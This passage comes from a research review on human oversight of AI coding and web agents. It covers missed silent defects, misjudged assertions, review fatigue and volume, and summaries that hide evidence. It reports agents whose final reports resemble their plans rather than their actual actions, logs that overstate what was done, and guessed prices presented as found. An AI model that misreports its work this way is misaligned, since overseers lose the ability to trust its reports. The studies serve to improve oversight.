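One task asked for a function that calculates what each member of a gym-style club owes from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them, when it should have subtracted them. If a member pays €40 and gets €40 back, the total should be zero, but this code gives €40.

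Many sensible-looking checks would not expose this bug. The example supplied with the task runs correctly, and so does a test with a cancelled charge, because cancellations should be ignored. To find the bug, a participant had to try a refund or read the code that handles refunds.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 attempts. The right-hand column below illustrates each outcome with the refund bug.

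| How the attempt ended | Attempts | What this could look like with the refund bug |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks | 6 | The checks pass, and the participant hands in the code |
| Made only general checks | 23 | Reruns the supplied example, or asks the agent to check its work |
| Tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 | Tries a cancelled charge |
| Misread revealing evidence | 5 | Tries a €40 charge with a €40 refund, sees €40 and moves on |
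| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Asks for a correction that doesn't work |
| Fixed it after a relevant check | 26 | Sees €40, corrects the code and gets zero |
| Fixed it another way | 2 | Corrects the code without a targeted test |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts. In 40 attempts they examined a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it as a result in 26.

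Participants failed most often when deciding what to check. They examined a relevant risk in only 40 of 71 attempts (56%). Once they had, they completed each later step, from producing the evidence to fixing the code, about 87% of the time. In 29 of the 43 misses, nobody examined a relevant risk. Telling these participants to check more would have helped little if they had only rerun the same example.

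The counts depend partly on judgment. One researcher classified the participants' messages and tests. A second researcher classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The method also records only visible actions, so it can miss a participant who read the code carefully and said nothing.

The defects varied greatly in difficulty. The refund bug was the easiest, and 9 of the 12 participants who encountered it fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed a bug in a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and one from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. One extra character caused the error by making a comparison "at or before" instead of "before". Participants' average confidence on that task was still 4.08 out of 5. Because difficulty varied so much, the overall rate of 39% depends heavily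 on which six defects the researchers chose.

The study compares silent and visible failures, but it doesn't compare the same bug with and without a warning. In the visible failure, the billing function returned an empty result, a much cruder mistake than the silent one, which ignored refunds. The researchers also didn't report how often participants wrongly suspected correct code. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can tell whether participants were bad at telling faulty code from correct code (a low d′) or reluctant to object (a high c).

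### After a visible failure, and after feedback

A visible failure might make people more careful with the next piece of code. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a blatant one, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That one success may have restored their trust in the agent.

That result held after adjusting for task difficulty, but it is fragile because the 11 attempts came from only six people and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a blatant one and 40% of those that came after. (The smaller groups add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.) Even the 39% isn't a clean baseline, because participants met the three kinds of code in the same order in both halves of the session, so everyone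 had already seen a visible failure by the second half.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. They then fixed many more of the silent defects.

| Stage reached | Before feedback (36 attempts) | After feedback (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Made any extra check | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a relevant risk | 18 | 22 |
| Produced revealing evidence | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect by this route | 11 | 19 |
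| Fixed the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

After feedback, participants checked about as often as before, but their checks were more effective. The clearest change was that they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 attempts that produced revealing evidence, compared with 11 of 15 before feedback. Once the researchers accounted for differences between tasks, only the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically reliable. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

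Every participant received feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants also learned from the feedback that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Reviewers at work seldom find out quickly which errors they missed, so the 28% that participants fixed before feedback may be a better guide to ordinary reviewing than the 39% overall.

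### Judging a single assertion

Some researchers have proposed that programmers review short statements about what code should do, instead of the code itself. One kind of statement is an assertion, a line of code that checks a condition and raises an error if it is false. For example, an assertion might check that a sorting function's output is in order. The proposal works only if programmers can tell when an assertion is wrong.

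In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, to each judge up to ten assertions that language models had written about short functions. Each function had one correct assertion and one incorrect one, and programmers saw a balanced mix of the two.

Programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both, and no higher when they judged accurately.

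Because this experiment included correct assertions, we can roughly calculate d′ and c. The detection rate was 49% and the false-alarm rate was 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.33. The hypothetical reviewer from the earlier sections has a similar c but a d′ of 1.1. So these programmers leaned towards accepting assertions, but they also had trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. Without that bias, they would have been right about 62% of the time on both kinds.

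The biggest gap came from a function that returns the values two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion goes through the first input, keeps every value that is also in the second input and occurs exactly once in the function's result, and requires the result to match the list of kept values.

| Value in the first list | Also in the second list? | Occurs once in the result, [1]? | Kept? |
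|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |

The assertion checks for [1, 1], so it raises an error when the function correctly returns [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion marked it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

The mistake is easy to overlook because the assertion contains a condition about values occurring once, which seems to match the requirement that the result have no repeats. But the condition counts values in the wrong list. The faulty assertion passes both examples in the function's documentation because neither has a repeated value in the first list. Trying the examples would have reassured a programmer for the same reason that the automatic checks reassured Dissanayake's participants.

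A second function with a large gap is meant to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Its faulty assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it fails to cover identical numbers, which are zero apart. About 18% of programmers caught that error.

The researchers then asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five functions, including these two. Developers often compared the assertion with the function's description piece by piece. This worked well when the assertion left out a requirement. One developer, for example, noticed that an assertion never checked for whole numbers. It should work less well when every requirement seems to have a counterpart in the assertion, as in the example with repeated values. In 18 of the 29 cases where developers judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an input that would break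 it, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a problem. A developer who suspects nothing may never look for such an input.

Programmers don't always lean towards acceptance. For a function that matches brackets, 82% correctly rejected the faulty assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy, unlike in Dissanayake's study. The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and were about single short functions, so the percentages may not apply to current agents' work.

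### Comments and explanations

Kaufman and Murali also varied the plain-English comment beside each assertion. Some comments described the assertion exactly. Others were incorrect, too strict or incomplete, and some assertions had no comment. For example, an incomplete comment for the list function mentioned shared values and sorting but left out the rule against repeats.

The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but they found no overall benefit, even from exact ones. An exact comment on a faulty assertion accurately describes the wrong condition, so a reader still has to compare it with what the function should do. The effect of comments didn't differ between correct and incorrect assertions, so there was no sign that they just made programmers more willing to accept assertions.

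Incomplete comments may have made programmers less accurate. The odds of a correct judgment were 42% lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). Programmers were right 54% of the time with incomplete comments and 63% with none, although that difference could be chance. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5) and spent longer on the task (112 seconds against 94). The evidence for lower accuracy is modest because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

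Confidence rose without any gain in judgment, as it did with the longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study. But incomplete and exact comments differ in content, so this experiment tests the quality of explanations rather than polish alone. Dissanayake's experiment doesn't isolate polish either, because it varied whether the code was correct and whether a failure was visible.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, came closer to testing the effect of polish. They asked 173 programmers to solve a problem in JavaScript, then gave them an AI's solution, with or without comments, to help them improve their own. Those given the commented version submitted code more similar to the AI's, whatever their expertise.

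All of the AI's solutions were correct, so copying them was a good decision and the experiment couldn't measure missed errors. The comments also explained how the code worked. ChatGPT wrote the two versions from separate prompts, so the code itself may have differed too. A test of polish alone would include faulty code and vary only features such as layout and variable names.

An AI can also explain code on request. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 computer science students six short Java programs to read, three with help from Google's Gemini and three without. While the students read, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and they pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more mental effort.

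With Gemini, students' responses were 11.2% slower, even excluding periods when they were typing. Students rated the work about as demanding with Gemini as without it, although the paper's title suggests they found it easier. They therefore seem not to have noticed the extra effort. They were also 6.9% slower during a later quiz about the code, when Gemini was no longer available. Quiz scores were almost identical in the two conditions, at 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4.

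The students' extra effort might have gone into comparing Gemini's explanations with the code, which would be useful in a review, or into switching between two screens. The programs contained no planted errors, and the quiz was too easy to show much difference in understanding. About a quarter of the students read Gemini's explanations instead of the code. One said they had "almost exclusively read the LLM output". A reviewer who did this would miss an error that the explanation omitted.

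Programmers may understand code less well when an agent writes it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which agents helped programmers finish a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When these programmers had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their advantage.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, suggests why programmers may not notice this loss. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand usually have to understand it first, or their changes won't work. When an agent's changes already pass the automatic tests, nothing forces reviewers to find out whether they understand those changes. Spinellis also argues that a language model's faulty code is harder to catch than a person's because the model produces plausible-looking code. Spinellis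 bases this argument on psychology and how the models work, and doesn't test it.

### How developers check agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put a lot of work into oversight before the agent started, by setting limits, agreeing on a plan and dividing large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, partly because the jobs were small, and did most of their checking at the end.

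At that point, many relied on shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, and one said they didn't care what happened in between. That saves time only if the agent followed the plan. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, which would have let through every silent defect in Dissanayake's study. (Tests can still help reviewers, depending on what they cover.)

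Developers also skimmed the agent's code, reasoning and summaries for anything that looked odd. One developer compared each piece of reasoning with the action that followed and, if they matched, concluded that the agent had done the right thing. This check can reveal actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, but not actions that follow from faulty reasoning, as when the museum agent assumed children pay half price and entered €21.

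When developers didn't know a language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed, although both could make the same mistake.

Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code behaved. Others checked prototypes lightly, since an error there would do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can follow. Their interviews show how developers say they work, but not how many errors developers miss with each habit.

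Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers studied the plan closely, lost interest as text filled the screen, and at the end mainly checked whether the spreadsheet looked right. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script contained. One said they left the code alone because it was "well-documented and readable enough". The agent had produced the right spreadsheet, so that decision may have been sound.

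Someone who quickly accepts an AI's suggestion may not have been fooled by it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted misleading suggestions in a tool that offers students one line of code at a time, such as a line that decreased a counter when the student needed to increase it. Among the 55 students, those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the misleading ones (a correlation of 0.73). Some of that correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts everything will accept the bad lines too. Students who accepted more of the misleading lines did only slightly worse on the finished program, perhaps because some of them corrected the lines later.

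A larger survey suggests developers know about the problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of about 200 developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging. In their reviews, 63% compared the output with the requirements and 56% inspected the changes, though 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code. Only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions.

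## How length and volume reduce what reviewers catch

Agents can produce more steps and more code than a person has time to read. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer, but length can also cause reviewers to miss errors even when it doesn't make them more confident. If review time is fixed, a longer transcript leaves less time for each step. Reviewers may also pay less attention to the later parts of a transcript than to the earlier ones. They may tire over a long session, which would affect whatever they review next, even if it is short. A long transcript can also put the two facts that reveal an error so far apart that someone who reads both doesn't connect them. Extra time would let reviewers spend longer on each step but could make fatigue worse.

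### A model of limited reading time

A simple model shows how much a shortage of time could matter by itself. Suppose a run contains one wrong step, and a reviewer reads some steps closely and skips the rest. Then

chance of a catch = share of steps read closely × chance of recognising the error when read

Suppose also that the reviewer has 30 minutes, takes 20 seconds to read a step closely, and recognises the error 70% of the time when they reach it. The reviewer then has time to read 90 steps closely.

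| Steps in the run | Share read closely | Chance of a catch | Time needed to read every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0.70 | 20 minutes |
| 120 | 75% | 0.53 | 40 minutes |
| 300 | 30% | 0.21 | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.06 | About 5½ hours |

The reviewer could instead skim all 300 steps at six seconds each. Skimming would be better only if they still recognised the error more than 21% of the time at that speed.

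The model is too pessimistic in some ways. It treats the steps a reviewer reads as a random sample, but someone who guesses that the child's price was the hard part of the museum task would read that step first. A reviewer who misses one mistake may also notice a later one, because one wrong step was often followed by another in the software runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied.

In other ways the model is too optimistic. It keeps recognition at 70% throughout, which leaves out fatigue and fading attention, and it assumes that a single step reveals the error. If the reviewer has to read two particular steps, such as the page with no child price and the later calculation that uses €21, the chance of a catch in the 60-step run is still 0.70. In the 300-step run, someone who reads 30% of the steps at random will read both only about 9% of the time, so the chance falls to about 0.06.

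The model also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly objects to one sound step in 200, they will object to a correct 60-step run 26% of the time, and to a correct 300-step run 36% of the time if they read 90 of its steps. With these numbers, the reviewer catches fewer errors and raises more false alarms on longer runs, which is a loss of sensitivity (d′) and not just a stronger tendency to accept.

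### Errors in the last file

Code review offers some of the best evidence on whether attention fades. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before merging into the shared code. Review tools typically list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files further down a pull request's list of changed files received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. The correlation was weak (−0.20), and only 26,685 of the pull requests had any review comments from people. Because the list is alphabetical, later files might also differ from earlier ones in ways the researchers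 didn't measure.

In one experiment, 106 people, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short Java files. The instructions were to review as usual and didn't mention bugs. One file calculated discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code gave nothing to those at level 2. Another file calculated shipping costs and lacked a `break` statement, so the code added the surcharge for unlisted countries to UK orders, on top of the UK surcharge. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of these files first and the other last.

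| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the missing discount (the number who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64% lower when its file came last. The difference for the missing "break" was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them thought the file's position had not affected whether they found each defect, so reviewers may not notice when their attention fades.

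Because the same defect appeared in both positions, the difference can't come from the content of the file. But everyone reviewed the same amount of code, so the experiment tested the effect of position, not length. It also doesn't show why position mattered. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention declines through a sequence, or that the earlier files use up working memory, the limited store of information people can hold in mind during a task. They didn't report false alarms, so we can't tell whether reviewers had become less able to see errors by the last file (a lower d′) or less inclined to report them (a higher c).

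Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for effects of file order in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a bug as escaping review if the next pull request to change the same file fixed a bug in it. By this measure, bugs escaped in 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The overall association between position and later bugs was very small (Cohen's d = 0.04).

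Even that small difference is hard to interpret. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes a file's position with the size of the pull request. The measure is also loose, because it relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' descriptions of their changes, and it flags more than half of all files. Some of those fixes must concern bugs that the earlier reviewers had no chance to see. A loose measure can hide a real effect, so the result doesn't contradict the experiment, but it gives little reason to expect an effect in everyday reviews as large as the one for the missing discount.

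In the same study, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by 8.7% for each extra file in the pull request. At that rate, ten extra files lower the odds by about 60%. But files that later needed a bug fix had been slightly more likely to receive comments, perhaps because reviewers could tell that they were difficult. Comments therefore show where reviewers were active, but not whether they caught the bug.

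### How much code to review at once

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, go slower than 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Smart Bear Software, which sold a code-review tool, popularised these limits in 2006 with a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. The general advice is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for the specific numbers.

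The study measured how many defects reviewers reported per 1,000 lines, but the total number of defects in the code was unknown. Suppose a 200-line change has four defects and reviewers find two, while a 1,000-line change has ten and reviewers find five. The number found per 1,000 lines drops from ten to five, although reviewers find half of the defects in both changes. Large changes could well contain fewer defects per line, for example if much of the code is routine.

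The advice on speed has a similar weakness. Describing defects takes time, so reviewers who find more of them could be slower even if reading slowly didn't help. Only an experiment that assigned reviewers to different speeds or review sizes could separate these explanations.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that bugs escaped review more often in small and large pull requests than in medium-sized ones. By their measure, bugs escaped in more than 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% in those with ten, and more than 59% in those with over 20. They suggest that a very small change can leave out context reviewers need, while a very large one spreads their attention too thinly. They don't recommend aiming for ten files. The pattern could also arise because programmers use small and large pull requests for different kinds of work.

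Dividing a long transcript into short pieces involves the same trade-off. The reviewer has less to read at once, but the page with a missing price and the calculation that fills in that price could end up in different pieces.

### Fatigue from checking

Most evidence on fatigue is self-reported. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more, who typically spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Developers linked the number and size of AI-assisted pull requests to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help them review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. However, only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with the heaviest workloads may have been more likely to respond. Developers also can't report errors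 they didn't notice.

According to the CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, Guangrui Fan and colleagues had sixty people work on three Python tasks, both without AI and with three different ways of getting help from the same model. They combined signs of checking and repair, such as failed runs, pauses, rewriting and switching between activities, into an index of "verification load". With AI, people worked faster, wrote more correct programs and reported a lower workload. But stress and fatigue rose during the tasks, and verification load accounted for part of the rise.

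This suggests that checking an AI's work can be tiring even when the AI is useful. But the researchers didn't assign people to high or low verification load, so people who were struggling for some other reason could have scored high on both load and fatigue. Participants were also writing programs, mostly in a single session, instead of judging finished work. The reported results cover how tired they felt but don't include how many errors they missed because they were tired.

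White and colleagues found that the extra mental effort of reading code with an AI assistant was about the same for programs of different sizes. They attribute this effort to having to understand the code and manage the exchange with the AI at the same time. If they are right, giving reviewers shorter pieces won't remove the extra effort. To test whether tiredness itself causes misses, researchers could give people the same transcript at either the start or the end of a long session.

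### When output outgrows the reviewers

In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 at the end of the study. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

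The company kept up mainly by sending work around its human reviewers.

| Kind of review | Share of pull requests before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, because the company had more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. This roughly matches the reading-time model's assumption that reviewers spread a fixed amount of close attention over more material.

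The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that such measures miss defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code.

A missed error leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. In Dissanayake's experiment, the code that ignored refunds ran without crashing. A company could use code like that for months, and a programmer who found the bug would probably fix it instead of removing the whole function. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI had multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and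 pull requests by 1.8.

Reviewers still checked AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Human review fell across the company partly because the company introduced AI reviewers and began approving some changes automatically.

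Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found less commenting in open-source AI projects too. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in the first quarter of 2024. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%, even though people still formally reviewed about 80% of them. For 42 accounts that submitted huge numbers of changes with automated tools, the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% later.

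Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If output grew that much overall, reviewers wrote at least as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Reviewers at He's company also kept up their commenting while covering a smaller share of the code.

A lower comment rate doesn't show that reviewers missed more errors, and Bodkin and colleagues treat it only as a sign of where to investigate. Comments would become sparser if reviewers read less carefully, but also if AI tools removed small mistakes before people saw the code, or if the code became wordier. Reviewers may also have changed what they look for. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said they now focused more on matters such as design and intent, which could take fewer comments than correcting individual lines.

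Neither field study can give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the code contained. Researchers would have to plant errors or thoroughly audit a sample of merged changes to find out.

### Errors spread across a transcript

An agent's step can look reasonable unless the reviewer remembers something from much earlier. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 49-step run in which an airline customer wanted to upgrade to business class for no more than $200. Upgrading both flights would have cost $408, so the customer asked about upgrading only the outbound one. At step 25 the agent correctly subtracted the $130 fare from the $282 business fare and offered the upgrade for $152. But the airline's rules, which the agent had received at the start, required all flights in a reservation to be in the same class. The agent spent much of the rest of the run on failed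 payments, then passed the customer to a human.

Most errors in the failed runs that Qi and colleagues collected were like this. In customer-service runs, 52% of the critical errors (the earliest mistakes responsible for failure) conflicted with the task's instructions, 46% conflicted with something earlier in the run, and only about 1% involved a contradiction within the step itself. In coding runs, the figures were 73%, 24% and 3%. These percentages are approximate because annotators often disagreed about which category an error belonged to. But even a careful reviewer would probably miss most of these errors if they judged each step on its own.

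Holding distant facts in mind seems to be a separate skill from reading carefully. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which programmers with greater working memory found more of the defects that involved several parts of the code, but working memory was only weakly related to finding other defects.

People also disagree about which steps are wrong. Qi and colleagues asked three computer science students to judge every step of 50 failed runs, which had 1,373 steps in total. The students had practised on other runs, and had to cite specific evidence whenever they marked a step as wrong. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.538. (Fleiss' kappa is a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people.)

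This figure isn't a detection rate, because two students could disagree either because one overlooked an error or because they had different standards for what counts as an error. Still, the students worked under better conditions than most reviewers, since they had training and clear rules and knew that every run had failed.

All three students agreed on 381 errors, or about 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical errors, and another 7% never affected anything. A reviewer who finds an error therefore has to keep reading to learn whether it mattered, which takes more time in a longer run. The students found it even harder to judge what became of each error, with a kappa of 0.378.

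For a larger collection, Qi and colleagues asked annotators to pick out only the critical error. Agreement was very high (0.91) for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and lower (0.67) for coding runs, which averaged 120. The lower figure overstates agreement, because the researchers had dropped 24 of the original 110 coding runs, keeping only those where at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. For both kinds of run, annotators had details of the failure and suggestions from three AI models.

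Length may explain some of the gap, but code is also harder to judge than a conversation about flights. AI models showed a similar pattern when they tried to locate the critical error. Existing methods chose the right step in 35–50% of the shortest runs and less than 15% of the longest, but the longer runs also involved different tasks.

None of these studies compared how well people caught the same error in a short transcript and a long one, so none isolates the effect of length. The closest evidence about reviewers comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which found that people missed small but consequential errors when they reviewed a long, detailed list of an agent's actions.

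## What summaries of an agent's steps show and hide

A summary is quicker to read than a full transcript, which is slow and tiring to search. But the transcript often contains evidence of an error, and the summary may leave out that evidence or repeat the error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this trade-off in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Its interface shows the agent's plan, each action, a summary of each group of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

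### The aquarium passes

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits a year.

Participants and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipe list in 5 of 10 and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12. The most common aquarium error resembles the one in the invented museum run. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of those three ended up with the right answer. (Three out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.)

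Other choices also affected the total. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

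Nine participants complained that the transcript was wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Four concentrated on the final result, and four looked further only if something in the output seemed unlikely. An estimated youth price usually wouldn't seem unlikely. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study had no comparison group, and participants were handling three tasks at once, so it can't show that wordiness caused the misses.

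Reading the transcript didn't always help. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, then read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

### How a summary can go wrong

A summary can mislead a reviewer by omitting something, by claiming more than the evidence supports, or by accurately repeating a false claim the agent made earlier. All three could happen in the museum run.

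| Problem | What the agent did or wrote | Summary | Where a reviewer could find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Guessed the child price and admitted it in its reasoning | "Adult €42, child €21" | The agent's reasoning, or the price page |
| Overgeneralization | Found one price on the museum's website | "All prices from the museum's website" | The price page |
| Repeated false claim | Wrote in its reasoning that the page listed a child price of €21 | "Child €21, as listed on the price page" | The price page only |

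A reviewer who compares the summary with the agent's own words can find the omission but not the repeated false claim, because both texts agree on the claim. To catch it, the reviewer needs the tool output or, as with the pizza order, the cart itself.

A summary can be useful even if it sometimes omits the evidence of an error. In the simple reading-time model, a reviewer with time to read 30% of a run's steps would be more likely to catch the error by reading a summary instead, if the summary kept the evidence more than 30% of the time and made it as easy to recognise as it is in the steps.

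### What agents leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports mention only about one action in eleven. They also gave a language model only the report from each session and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were real with the share of real actions that were listed. The average score across 5,289 sessions was 0.20 out of 1.

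Reports normally left out many of the agent's actions, so sparse reports only weakly indicated problems. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then compared 2,327 reports with both the agent's plan and its log. When agents followed their plans, their reports resembled what they had done. The further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plans rather than their actions (a rank correlation of 0.55). Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a description of the work. If they checked such a report against the plan, they might find that both described steps the agent never took.

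This comparison is coarse because it sorted actions into six broad types and the typical report made only four claims. It shows that reports drift towards plans, but not that any particular statement was false.

### Claims that grow broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about particular people into a general statement, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

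One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. That wording left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did so much less often. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary.

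These figures partly reflect a strict standard, because a change of tense was enough to count. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. The models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier, but newer ones make related mistakes.

Zyskind (2026, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*) asked current models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the models couldn't see. For these, the models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check the earlier papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

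In separate checks on questions that Zyskind made by altering published ones, the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims about the more heavily altered questions, but only 15 of 245 correct claims about the lightly altered ones. So the models could often recognise an overstatement they had made in an ordinary answer, and were not just being stricter in the separate checks.

Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the 40 questions to be open but stated this plainly in only 8% of its answers.

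These studies concern scientific papers, not agent transcripts, and didn't measure how many errors people missed. But they suggest that a second pass comparing each claim in a summary with its source could be useful.

### False claims that pass through

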